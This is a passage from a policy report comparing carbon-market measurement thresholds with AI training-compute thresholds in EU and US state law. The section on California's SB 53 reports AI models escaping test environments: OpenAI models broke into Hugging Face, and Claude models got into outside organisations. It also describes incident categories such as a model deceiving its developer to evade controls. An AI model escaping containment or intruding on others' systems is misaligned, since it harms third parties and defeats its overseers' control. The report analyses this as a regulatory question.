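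The trial can't isolate the effect of ending payment by the audited plant, because all the changes except accuracy pay began together. Duflo and colleagues expected the changes to depend on one another. A plant could bribe an auditor on a flat fee if nobody rechecked the readings, and rechecks would do less good if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor. Reported pollution at the treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that it helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. The results support combining independent appointment with proper fees and surprise checks, and they don't contradict the European finding that appointment by the regulator made no clear difference.

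### Faked coal samples in China

China's national carbon market opened in July 2021 and at first covered only power companies. Plants calculate their emissions from the amount of coal they burn and its carbon content, which laboratories measure from samples. A plant without test results had to use a default value, which the government set very high in December 2019 to encourage testing. Dialogue Earth's *Better data is key to success of China's carbon market* reports that the announcement came too late to increase testing of that year's coal, and that some observers think it tempted companies to fake results instead.

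A plant in Inner Mongolia altered the dates of its coal tests, which affected allowances for at least a million tonnes, worth $7 million. The fine for fraud was $3,000 to $4,500. In March 2022 the environment ministry accused four consultancies of fraud or negligence (S&P Global, 2022). It said one, Zhongtan Nengtou, had advised power companies to prepare fake coal samples and promised clients they could profit from their allowances. Staff from another "mainly walked around and took pictures" during inspections. A third, SinoCarbon, blamed quarantine rules and said companies had deceived it with false documents.

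Provincial governments, rather than the plants, chose and paid the official verifiers, but they set aside little money and preferred local agencies, some of which were less experienced. China had therefore adopted one part of the Gujarat reform without its fees and rechecks. More than 99 per cent of the 2,162 power companies officially complied in the first period, but that is weak evidence that their emissions data are true.

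The fraud could be detected because the plants had burned coal and kept records of it. The ministry sent 31 teams to check emissions reports, according to China Daily. Plants now have to submit supporting documents every month. In 2024, officials in Chongqing found 286 problems in the submissions of 32 power companies and returned submissions 203 times, according to 重庆市生态环境局's *关于2024年度纳入全国碳市场发电行业月度信息化存证情况的通报*. Most were missing documents or documents that did not support the figures.

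Chongqing also began retesting coal in 2025, twice a year for power plants and three times a year for cement plants, under 重庆市生态环境局's *关于开展2025年全国碳市场重点排放单位煤质分析比对工作的通知*. But the plants are allowed to mail the samples themselves, so they could still send different coal, as plants have done before.

Penalties have also risen. China's cabinet issued a regulation in February 2024 because the ministry's own rules had not stopped the manipulation, according to Climate Cooperation China. The regulation introduced fines of up to 2 million yuan, or about $280,000 (ESG Today, *China Sets Tougher Regulations for Carbon Trading Market*). Firms that don't surrender allowances on time now face an initial fine of 1 million to 5 million yuan (China Daily, *Noncompliant emitting entities face stiffer fines*, 2026).

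Even accurate data would not have guaranteed lower emissions, because the market began without a fixed cap. A plant received allowances according to how much electricity it generated, so an efficient plant could earn more by running more. *China's carbon market may reward cleaner plants while increasing output* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports an estimate by the economists Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond that emissions from more efficient coal plants rose by about 5 per cent relative to less efficient ones. That doesn't show that total emissions rose, since efficient plants may have replaced dirtier ones.

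### Correcting the rules

The European Commission could not investigate or cancel the Kyoto credits that UN bodies had approved, so it restricted which ones firms could use. At first it had limited power even over the EU's own allowances. Before phase 2, it asked governments to cut their planned allocations by 10 per cent, but Poland and Estonia challenged it in court and won. In 2013 a single cap replaced national allocations, which removed that obstacle.

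The EU could also make up for past mistakes by cancelling surplus allowances. Buyers of forest credits have no similar remedy. Verra's stricter 2023 method may improve future credits, but it can't undo emissions that companies have already justified with old ones.

A government that can correct a metric can also change it to make its record look better. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air argues that China did this with carbon intensity, the amount of carbon dioxide emitted per unit of economic output. The Standard reported in *China's new carbon metrics 'erased half' of emissions growth* that earlier official figures implied emissions had grown by 14 per cent between 2020 and 2025, while new ones imply 7 per cent. The difference is about 700 million tonnes a year.

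China does not publish its method, so the researchers had to infer the changes. The new figures appear to leave out fossil fuels used as raw materials in the growing chemical industry and to include process emissions from industries such as cement, where output has fallen. Either choice could be reasonable, but changing the definition partway through a target period makes progress harder to judge.

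### How well do these factors explain the record?

The table compares seven cases, and some of the entries are matters of judgement.

| Metric | Counts something that happened | Outsiders can check it | Passes errors to another emitter | Rules corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU allowances | Yes | Yes | Rarely | Yes, repeatedly | Real cuts |
| China's allowances | Yes | Partly | Yes, through sales | Since 2021 | Unclear |
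| HFC-23 credits | Partly | Partly | Yes | Late | Mostly real |
| Russian and Ukrainian JI credits | No | Partly | Yes | No | Mostly false |
| Forest credits | No | Partly | Yes, if they replace cuts | Late | Mostly false |
| Indian wind credits | No | Partly | Yes | Late | At least half false |
| Car tests | Yes, in a laboratory | Yes | No | Late | About a third real |

No single column separates the successes from the failures. HFC-23 credits resemble the failed credits in most respects, and car tests share several strengths with the EU ETS. There are almost as many possible explanations as cases, and the weaknesses tend to occur together, so we can't tell from the record which mattered most. Forest credits, for example, had an uncertain baseline, buyers and sellers who both gained from inflating it, and auditors paid by the developer. Fixing only one of these problems might have achieved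 little.

Political support may also explain both good measurement and real cuts. A government that wants lower emissions is more likely to pay for inspectors, and also to tighten the cap, subsidise wind power and close coal plants. Comparing regulated and unregulated plants in the same country helps show whether the EU ETS cut emissions, but it doesn't show why European measurement was good enough for the scheme to work.

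The Gujarat trial avoids this problem because it randomly assigned plants to get better audits. All the plants faced the same regulator, so political support can't explain the difference in pollution. But better audits probably worked only because the regulator was willing to act on them. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about a tenth of the plants at least once.

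## Do size cut-offs that trigger reporting work in pollution law?

Size cut-offs in pollution law have succeeded in getting large polluters to report. About 8,000 American facilities report roughly half of the country's greenhouse gas emissions. Publishing the reports also seems to have cut emissions by 7 or 8 per cent at the plants that had to file them, although some power companies may have let their smaller, unreported plants get dirtier.

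These cut-offs are the closest carbon precedent for an AI compute threshold, because they are triggers rather than targets or currencies. They can fail if they miss plants that matter or if owners rearrange their business to stay below them.

### Measuring capacity or measuring emissions

The EU ETS covers any site that burns fuel and has a rated thermal input above 20 megawatts (MW), the rate at which its boilers can take in energy at full power. Some industries have their own limits, such as 500 tonnes a day for cement kilns and 2.5 tonnes an hour for steel plants (Bogachev and Venmans).

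All these limits are based on a plant's capacity, which may be a poor guide to its actual emissions. A 20 MW gas boiler running all year emits about 35,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but one that heats a hospital for 2,000 hours a year emits about 8,000. A 19 MW coal boiler running all year emits more than 50,000 tonnes and stays outside the scheme.

In return, the EU gets a number that is hard to manipulate. An inspector can read a boiler's capacity off its nameplate, and the owner can't lower it by burning less for a few months. Splitting the capacity among several small boilers doesn't help much, because the rules add up the units on a site, although since 2013 they have ignored units below 3 MW. However, an owner with two small sites can stay outside the scheme while a rival with the same total capacity on one site is covered.

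Bogachev and Venmans argue that firms could not choose which side of the size cut-off they fell on, because the size of a plant is hard to change. This is convincing for plants that existed when the EU adopted the rules in 2003, but less so for later ones, because an owner replacing an old boiler can order a smaller model. Bogachev and Venmans don't test whether any owners did this.

From 2013 the EU let governments exempt small emitters from its carbon market to spare them the paperwork. Britain exempted hospitals and some other plants, using limits of 35 MW of heating capacity and 25,000 tonnes of emissions a year. Emissions therefore helped determine which plants could leave the market, although capacity had determined which were included.

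The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) bases the cut-offs for its Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program on emissions from the start. The most common cut-off is 25,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent a year, about the emissions from 2,200 homes' energy use. Owners therefore have to know a plant's emissions to find out whether they must measure them. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) explains that they first make a rough calculation from the plant's fuel use and standard emission factors. Plants above the cut-off then use more accurate methods, and the largest units need monitors that measure emissions directly, at a fixed cost of $25,000 to $75,000 each.

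A plant can leave the programme only after it has stayed under 25,000 tonnes for five years in a row, or under 15,000 for three (Yang, Muller and Liang 2021, *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions*). If it reaches 25,000 again in any year, it must start reporting again. A plant that falls from 26,000 tonnes to 24,000 must therefore keep reporting for five more years.

### Did publishing the figures cut emissions?

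The US programme does not limit emissions, so any cut it caused must have come from measuring or publishing them. Congress funded it in 2008, when many people expected a national carbon price, which never came. Plants began measuring in January 2010, but EPA published no data until January 2012, which helps researchers separate the effect of measuring from that of publishing.

Tomar compared industrial facilities in the US with similar ones in Canada, where large emitters had been disclosing their emissions since 2004. The comparison covers 2010 to 2013 and adjusts for natural gas prices, which fracking was lowering in the US. After the EPA published the first reports, US facilities cut their emissions by 7.9 per cent relative to the Canadian ones.

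Tomar found no significant change in emissions in 2010 and 2011, when plants were only measuring and reporting privately. The 95 per cent range runs from a cut of 3.1 per cent to a rise of 11 per cent. This result is weaker than the main one because most US plants had no emissions figures before 2010. Tomar estimated the missing figures from carbon monoxide records, a method that explained only 42 per cent of the variation when he checked it against real data.

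Publication may have mattered because managers could compare their plants with their rivals'. Plants that looked dirtier than similar local ones in the 2010 figures made larger cuts in 2012. The 2011 figures, which were more recent but still unpublished, did not predict the cuts. Tomar found no strong evidence of pressure from investors, customers or the public, but plants cut about 5 per cent more in states whose senators had supported climate laws. If fear of legislation was part of the reason, publishing the figures would achieve less where nobody expects a law to follow.

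Yang and colleagues studied power plants, which Tomar had left out. The US government already published emissions data for these plants, including those below the 25,000-tonne reporting threshold, but in a form that was hard to use. Their study therefore tests whether drawing attention to existing figures changes emissions. Between 2004 and 2018, reporting plants cut their emissions per megawatt-hour by 7 per cent relative to plants below the threshold.

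The cut was 10 per cent at plants owned by publicly traded firms, which Yang and colleagues attribute to pressure from shareholders. In other industries, Tomar found larger cuts at plants whose owners were not publicly traded. The effect was about the same size in both studies, but the researchers explain it differently.

The estimate for power plants is less reliable. Large coal plants report, and many were losing business to cheap gas or switching to it during those years. The main model controls for differences between counties and between years, but it would not control for a trend that affected big coal plants more than small gas ones. It also assumes that the programme did not affect the smaller plants, but Yang and colleagues' own results suggest that it did.

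Britain's reporting rule applies to companies instead of plants. Since 2013, companies incorporated in the UK and listed on a stock exchange have had to publish their emissions. Downar and colleagues compared these companies' plants with plants owned by other European firms and estimated that the rule cut emissions by about 8 per cent, although Tomar quotes their estimate as 14 per cent. The companies' profit margins did not change measurably. The EU ETS already published these plants' emissions, so the study also measures the effect of making the data more prominent. Because the EU ETS caps total emissions, some of the cuts may not have lowered Europe's total.

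### What happened below the line

Some American power companies own plants both above and below the 25,000-tonne reporting threshold. Yang and colleagues found that these companies cut emission rates at the plants that had to report and raised them by 25 to 56 per cent at those that did not. In the later journal version, Yang, Muller and Liang conclude that the reduction "no longer holds at the firm level".

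This may not be a complete failure, because a company's average emission rate can rise while its total emissions fall. Suppose a company has a large plant that emits a million tonnes a year, at a rate of 1 tonne per megawatt-hour, and a small one that emits 10,000 tonnes, at a rate of 0.6. The large plant's rate falls by 7 per cent to 0.93, and the small plant's rises by 25 per cent to 0.75. The simple average of the two rates then rises from 0.80 to 0.84. But if both plants produce as much electricity as before, the company's emissions fall from 1,010,000 tonnes to 942,500.

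Yang and colleagues calculated an average emission rate for each firm. If that average counts every plant equally, it could hide a real fall in total emissions. A plant below the cut-off emits less than 25,000 tonnes, so even a 56 per cent increase there adds at most about 14,000 tonnes. Small plants may also have become dirtier for reasons unrelated to the reporting rule, since many run only when demand peaks and waste fuel each time they start. The finding is good evidence of a problem below the cut-off, but weaker evidence that this problem cancelled the cuts above it.

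Tomar could not observe industrial plants below the reporting threshold, because they don't file reports, so he looked for indirect signs that production had moved. Emissions per unit of output fell by about 7 per cent at reporting plants, which wouldn't happen if owners had simply moved production elsewhere, though the estimate is not statistically significant once he includes all his control variables. Two other results also suggest that production did not move. The cuts were concentrated in industries such as cement, where production is hard to move abroad, and American firms raised their capital spending by 2.5 per cent of assets relative to Canadian ones.

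The French study by Colmer and colleagues found no sign of leakage abroad or to unregulated firms. It measured emissions for whole firms, so a company could not have produced the cut by moving fuel use to one of its own smaller plants.

An advantage of Britain's approach is that a company that must report all its emissions can't lower its reported total by moving them between its own plants. It could still buy high-emission parts from a supplier. *Mandatory GHG Disclosure and Corporate Emissions*, a conference paper by Tan, Luo and Su that compares several countries, found that mandatory disclosure also reduced Scope 3 emissions, the category that includes suppliers. This is mildly reassuring, but companies usually estimate their suppliers' emissions from averages, which won't show that a particular supplier has become dirtier.

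### Staying just under the line

Whether owners try to stay under a line depends on what lies above it. Suppose reporting costs a plant R dollars a year and cutting a tonne costs c dollars. If the plant emits E tonnes, ducking under the line saves money only when

c × (E − 25,000) < R.

EPA's *Reconsideration of the Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program* (2025) estimates that ending or suspending nearly all the reporting would save $303 million a year, or about $38,000 for each of the 8,000 reporting facilities and suppliers. If cutting a tonne costs $40, only plants within 950 tonnes (about 4 per cent) of the reporting threshold would save money by cutting emissions to get below it. A plant must also stay below the threshold for five years before it can stop reporting, which makes this less attractive. Oil and gas companies account for $256 million of the savings, so the typical factory has even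 less to gain.

Plants cross the reporting cut-off in both directions. Tomar reports that emissions had fallen by 33.2 per cent at plants that eventually left the programme, enough to take a plant from 37,000 tonnes to 25,000. Emissions had risen by 10.3 per cent at plants that joined later, often because the plants were growing. Neither figure shows that the cut-off changed anyone's behaviour, since a plant can leave only if its emissions fall, and some that left may have been losing business anyway.

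Researchers usually test for avoidance by counting plants in narrow bands just above and below the cut-off. If 200 plants emit between 24,000 and 25,000 tonnes and only 120 emit between 25,000 and 26,000, some owners are probably aiming to stay under 25,000. The US programme's data are of little use for this test because most plants below the cut-off don't report. Much of the evidence of gaming is therefore missing unless someone collects data on both sides of a reporting cut-off, as the US government does for power plants.

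Avoidance is easier to see under the Clean Air Act, the main US air pollution law, where the duties are heavier. A plant generally needs a federal operating permit if it could emit 100 US tons or more a year of a pollutant such as sulphur dioxide. Regulators calculate this potential by assuming the plant runs at full power all year, unless the owner accepts a legally binding limit. They call a plant that falls below the threshold this way a "synthetic minor" source.

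For example, a generator that emits 0.05 tons an hour could emit 438 tons a year. Its owner agrees to run it for no more than 1,800 hours a year, which caps its annual emissions at 90 tons and avoids the federal permit. If the owner had planned to run it for 4,000 hours, the agreement cuts pollution from 200 tons to 90. If the owner had only wanted 1,500 hours, it cuts nothing, though it prevents a later expansion. If the owner buys a second generator for another site, the pollution moves there. The paperwork for the first generator would be the same in all three cases.

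The law deliberately offers this bargain, and a plant that stays within its limit does pollute less than its capacity would allow. That reduction depends on enforcement, and EPA's inspector general called for closer oversight of these permits in 2021. As in the EU, the law counts neighbouring units under common control together, so an owner can't turn one large plant into several small ones on paper.

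Clustering is clearer among farms. Stacy Sneeringer and Nigel Key found in 2011 that some American hog farms appeared to keep their herds just below the size at which stricter federal water pollution rules applied. A smaller herd produces less manure, so the water near that farm may be cleaner. But demand for pork doesn't fall, so the other pigs may be raised on another farm that is also just under the limit.

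### Moving the line

A cut-off written into a statute can become badly unsuitable when the law is applied to a new pollutant. The Clean Air Act's thresholds of 100 and 250 tons a year suit sulphur dioxide, but an ordinary office building can emit that much carbon dioxide. When EPA began to regulate greenhouse gases in 2010, it estimated that applying the old thresholds would raise the number of sources needing operating permits from fewer than 15,000 to about 6.1 million. It instead set a threshold of 100,000 tons for most sources. The Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that an agency could not rewrite a number Congress had put in the law.

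The reporting programme has the opposite problem, because its cut-offs are in EPA's own rules, which a new administration can try to repeal. In September 2025 EPA proposed to end reporting permanently for 46 types of source, including power stations, steelworks and the plants that make HFC-23, and to suspend most oil and gas reporting until 2034. EPA (2025) argued that the programme had "no material impact on improving human health and the environment". Tomar's study is evidence against that claim. However, the programme's main purpose was to gather information for later policies, and Congress has not passed the carbon price it was meant to inform.

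By early November 2026, EPA had not finalized the repeal. EPA (2026) announced in October that plants would have until 10 March 2027 to submit their 2025 emissions reports, originally due in March 2026. Two environmental groups sued over the delay on 22 October, according to National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026). The 25,000-tonne threshold is therefore still law, but the public has no new reports from the plants above it.

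Many of the companies that have to report asked EPA to keep at least part of the programme. National Law Review's *With Federal Greenhouse Gas Reporting in Limbo, States Expand GHG Reporting* (2026) explains that some need the figures to comply with foreign laws or to show that their products cause fewer emissions than competitors'. But in 2009, the vast majority of the 766 letters to EPA that Tomar counted about the proposed rules for burning fuel came from manufacturers who thought the requirements excessive.

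At least nine states refer to the federal rules in their own programmes, and some of those programmes could lose their measurement methods if EPA repeals the rules. Other states are preparing to manage without EPA. Colorado wrote its own reporting forms when the federal software wasn't ready, and Washington has lowered its reporting threshold for electricity companies from 10,000 tonnes to anything above zero, starting with their 2027 emissions.

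## What have AI compute thresholds caught and missed?

Compute thresholds have caught the best-known developers of advanced AI, but they miss many of the models those developers build. California's law did not cover a serious intrusion by AI agents in July 2026, because of how it defines a reportable incident. Technical progress is making training compute a worse guide to what a model can do, but nobody has documented a developer gaming a threshold.

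### What each law attaches to its line

The table lists the main laws that single out AI models by training compute, with the American executive order that came before them.

| Law | Line | What it requires above the line | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP, as a presumption | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties apply since August 2025; the Commission can fine developers since August 2026 |
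| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 | All developers: a public report on each new model, and incident reports. Developers with revenue above $500 million: also a safety framework and risk assessments | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Much the same as California, with a shorter deadline for incident reports | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Framework similar to California's | Safety frameworks, public disclosure and incident reports | Enacted |
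| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Tell the federal government about training runs and safety tests | Rescinded in January 2025 |

The EU presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its test results and number of users, and it can change the threshold without a new act of parliament.

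California has no such flexibility. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP is not a "frontier model" under SB 53, however capable it is. Anyone who trains or starts to train a model above the threshold becomes a frontier developer. A developer that releases such a model must publish basic facts about it, such as its supported languages and intended uses, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers Of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their assessments of catastrophic risk. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

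The bill's supporters narrowed it to answer opponents, according to a September 2025 committee analysis (California Legislature, 2025). They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, excluded models below the compute threshold and dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The state's Department of Technology will recommend updates each year, as the California Governor's Office (2025) announced when Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law, but only the legislature can change the threshold. The US Environmental Protection Agency had much the same problem with the Clean Air Act, because it could not rewrite the law's thresholds for carbon dioxide.

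The revenue test creates another gap. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised billions of dollars by 2025 without selling a product. If a company like that trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would have to publish the report on the model but not a safety framework.

New York and Illinois took their approach from California, according to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also groups the three states' laws together because they all rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The executive order required less, and the US Commerce Department never finalised the detailed reporting rules it proposed under the order in September 2024.

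### How many models are above each line?

Few developers publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. If they know a model's size and how much text its developer used, they can approximate the compute for pre-training, the main training run, with

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters.

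Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. It has 405 billion parameters, so the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the EU threshold. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained V3, released five months later, on 14.8 trillion tokens. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, so its training compute comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 beat Llama 3.1 on most benchmarks. The EU could still designate a model like V3, but California would have to change its law to cover one.

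When a developer reveals neither number, outsiders estimate compute from its chips. If 100,000 Nvidia H100s, each rated at about 10^15 FLOP per second, ran at 35 per cent of their rated speed, they would perform 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. But the developer might spend only a third of that time on the model it releases and the rest on experiments, so the model would have used 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just below California's threshold. Outsiders can observe a data centre more easily than how the developer divides its time, so their estimates can be wrong by a factor of three or more.

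By June 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, had identified more than 30 trained with over 10^25 FLOP, including models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Mistral. Developers announced about two a month during 2024, and even at that pace there would be more than 60 by December 2026.

Far fewer models are above 10^26. Epoch estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 were above it, and projected about ten such models by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Leading developers usually have several large models, so Epoch's projection for 2026 implies that fewer than ten companies are above California's line. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast 103 to 306 models above the EU's line by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above California's.

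These counts suggest that both thresholds pick out companies fairly well. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had all published safety frameworks before Newsom signed SB 53. A carbon offset is called additional if the cut would not have happened without it, and by that test most of the frameworks were not additional. The law did turn a voluntary practice into a legal duty, with penalties for false statements.

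### Anthropic's claim about its 2026 models

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in December 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOP. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, gave the same figure on 4 December and added that many had used far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. If this is right, most of a leading developer's models that year fall below California's threshold.

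McCandlish didn't explain what the figure includes, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified it. It is unclear whether he counted reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, or the computation that other models used to generate training data. California's SB 53 counts reinforcement learning but doesn't mention computation used to generate training data, while the EU counts both. The same model could therefore have a lower total under SB 53 than under the EU's rules.

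Anthropic's claim fits what it has said before. In early 2025 it told the academic Ethan Mollick that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. The programmer Simon Willison quoted this correction on his blog. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and reaches 35 per cent of its rated speed, $30 million buys about 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP. That would put the model above the EU's threshold and well below California's.

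Outside estimates for leading models are much higher, at close to 10^27 FLOP. Epoch put Grok 4, released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. These estimates and McCandlish's statement could both be true, because McCandlish said "most" models, and Anthropic's 2026 range included small ones such as Haiku 5.5 as well as the larger Fable 5.2. Anthropic's biggest models might be above 10^26 while the rest are below. Outsiders may also have overestimated the compute, perhaps by assuming that developers use a whole data centre for a single training run.

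The claim matters more for Anthropic's duties on each model than for its duties as a company. A developer becomes subject to SB 53 by training one model above the line, and Anthropic has treated itself as covered, publishing a compliance framework for the law in December 2025. But SB 53 requires no public report when Anthropic releases a Claude model below the line. The public has lost little so far because Anthropic publishes long safety reports on its models anyway, but a developer that wanted to disclose less about such a model would be free to do so.

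### Why California's law did not cover the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents", but *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said this one did not meet the law's reporting threshold.

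That threshold concerns harm, not compute. The text of SB 53 that the California Legislature passed covers four kinds of incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury;
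- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around its controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

The intrusion injured nobody, which rules out the first and third kinds. An unsupervised cyberattack by a model counts towards a catastrophic risk only if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. No such harm followed, so the second kind doesn't apply either.

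Only the fourth is open to argument, because lawyers could dispute whether the models both got around controls and deceived their developer. They did escape a test environment, which is a way of getting around controls. But their developer had set them a hacking task and reduced their tendency to refuse such work, and breaking into another company's computers isn't the same as deceiving the developer.

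The definition was therefore enough to exclude the intrusion, and the state would have reached the same answer even if both of OpenAI's models had been ten times above the compute threshold.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, supports this reading. The bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, also used 10^26 FLOP, along with a test of training cost. But its definition of an incident included a model acting on its own initiative in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had yet been hurt. That definition might well have covered the Hugging Face intrusion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that choosing the narrower law had been a mistake.

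Officials have also treated the definition as the problem. In September Newsom asked state agencies how to extend incident reports to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The agencies' review of 16 November, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommends wider reporting and a 48-hour deadline instead of 15 days, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Neither CalMatters' list of recommendations nor the governor's summary in Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) mentions a change to the compute threshold.

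The recommendations don't bind anyone until legislators approve them (UA.News, *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*). None was law as the legislature prepared to return on 7 December (Wiblin, *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*).

OpenAI has asked for a broader law too. In August it said that SB 53 should require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The EU's voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025, already lists serious cybersecurity breaches among the incidents developers should report. The code shows that lawmakers could have defined reportable incidents more widely without changing a compute threshold.

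Even with a wider definition, SB 53's reporting duty would not cover an intrusion by a model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, because the duty concerns frontier models. Engadget notes that Anthropic disclosed in July that Claude models had also escaped test environments and got into three outside organisations. Some Claude models are below the compute line, and if any of those were involved, California would have no right to a report about them even under the broader definition.

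In the week the governor released the review, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, although the company fell outside SB 53's reporting rule.

### Has anyone stayed under a line on purpose?

Nobody has publicly documented a developer keeping a training run below a legal threshold to avoid the duties that apply above it. Scholars have catalogued ways to do so, but this shows only that avoidance is possible. McCandlish's claim isn't evidence of avoidance either, because Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed, accepts that the law covers it and has commercial reasons to build models that are cheap to run.

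Developers also have little incentive so far to stay below the threshold. At $2 an hour for each H100 and 35 per cent of rated speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $160 million. A developer above the threshold has to write reports that the largest companies mostly wrote already. Avoiding those reports would not be worth training a weaker model, unless the model was going to be close to the threshold anyway. Power plants and factories in the US greenhouse gas programme had similarly little reason to avoid reporting.

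Still, researchers would struggle to detect avoidance. If an outside estimate is 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure might be anywhere from about 3 × 10^25 to more than 2 × 10^26. That range is too wide to reveal the clustering just under the threshold that researchers look for among polluting plants. Developers below the threshold don't have to tell California how much compute they used. The lack of documented cases is therefore only modest evidence that developers aren't avoiding the threshold.

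Companies can also influence a threshold before it becomes law, as European firms did when they supplied the forecasts behind the first carbon caps. Opponents of SB 53 used ordinary lobbying to secure a higher revenue test and no audit requirement. This has changed who must do what under the law more clearly than any known attempt to stay under 10^26 FLOP.

### How the measure weakens without gaming

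Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that better training methods had halved the compute needed for a fixed score on language tests about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. If it halves every eight months, the compute needed falls tenfold in about 27 months.

President Biden's order adopted a threshold of 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, when no known model had reached it. If the compute needed to match a given model kept halving every eight months, a developer in December 2026 would need about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, less than half the EU's threshold, to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP and 2023 methods. The rate since 2023 may be different, and tests of language prediction are a poor guide to dangerous skills. But even with a halving every 14 months, the slow end of the estimate, the requirement would have fallen to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

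Growing budgets have the opposite effect, pushing more models over a fixed threshold each year. The same threshold can therefore catch more models while also missing more of those that would have seemed dangerous when legislators chose it. A rising number of models above the threshold doesn't show that the measure still works.

Reinforcement learning has loosened the link between compute and capability further. Kaplan illustrated this with pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before its developer refines it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed a limit on that number to slow AI development, and Kaplan argued that it would miss too much. He compared it with scores on Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index of AI capabilities:

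| Model | Pre-training loss (lower is better) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models had almost equally good pre-training, but their scores differ by 22 points. A limit on pre-training loss would have caught GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Scores also rose from 130 to 140 across three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, with almost no change in loss.

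Loss isn't the same as compute, and Kaplan had an interest in arguing against his competitor's proposal. But Epoch's compute estimates support his point. In September 2025 it judged that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, a weaker model released six months earlier, because OpenAI had put more of its effort into training after the main run. A threshold set between the two would have flagged only the weaker model.

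SB 53 counts reinforcement learning compute, so developers can't avoid the threshold by shifting compute from pre-training to reinforcement learning. But a FLOP of reinforcement learning can add much more capability than a FLOP of pre-training, at least while developers use little of it. That advantage may shrink as they use more. At the launch of Grok 4, xAI indicated that it had used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training.

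The third cause is computation at the time of use, which neither SB 53 nor the EU's threshold counts. Developers can let a finished model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and choose the best answer. In December 2024 the ARC Prize Foundation tested an early version of o3 on a set of visual puzzles. With the same training compute, it solved 75.7 per cent under a spending limit and 87.5 per cent when OpenAI gave it about 172 times as much computation during the test.

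## Is a crude AI threshold useful, or does it give false assurance?

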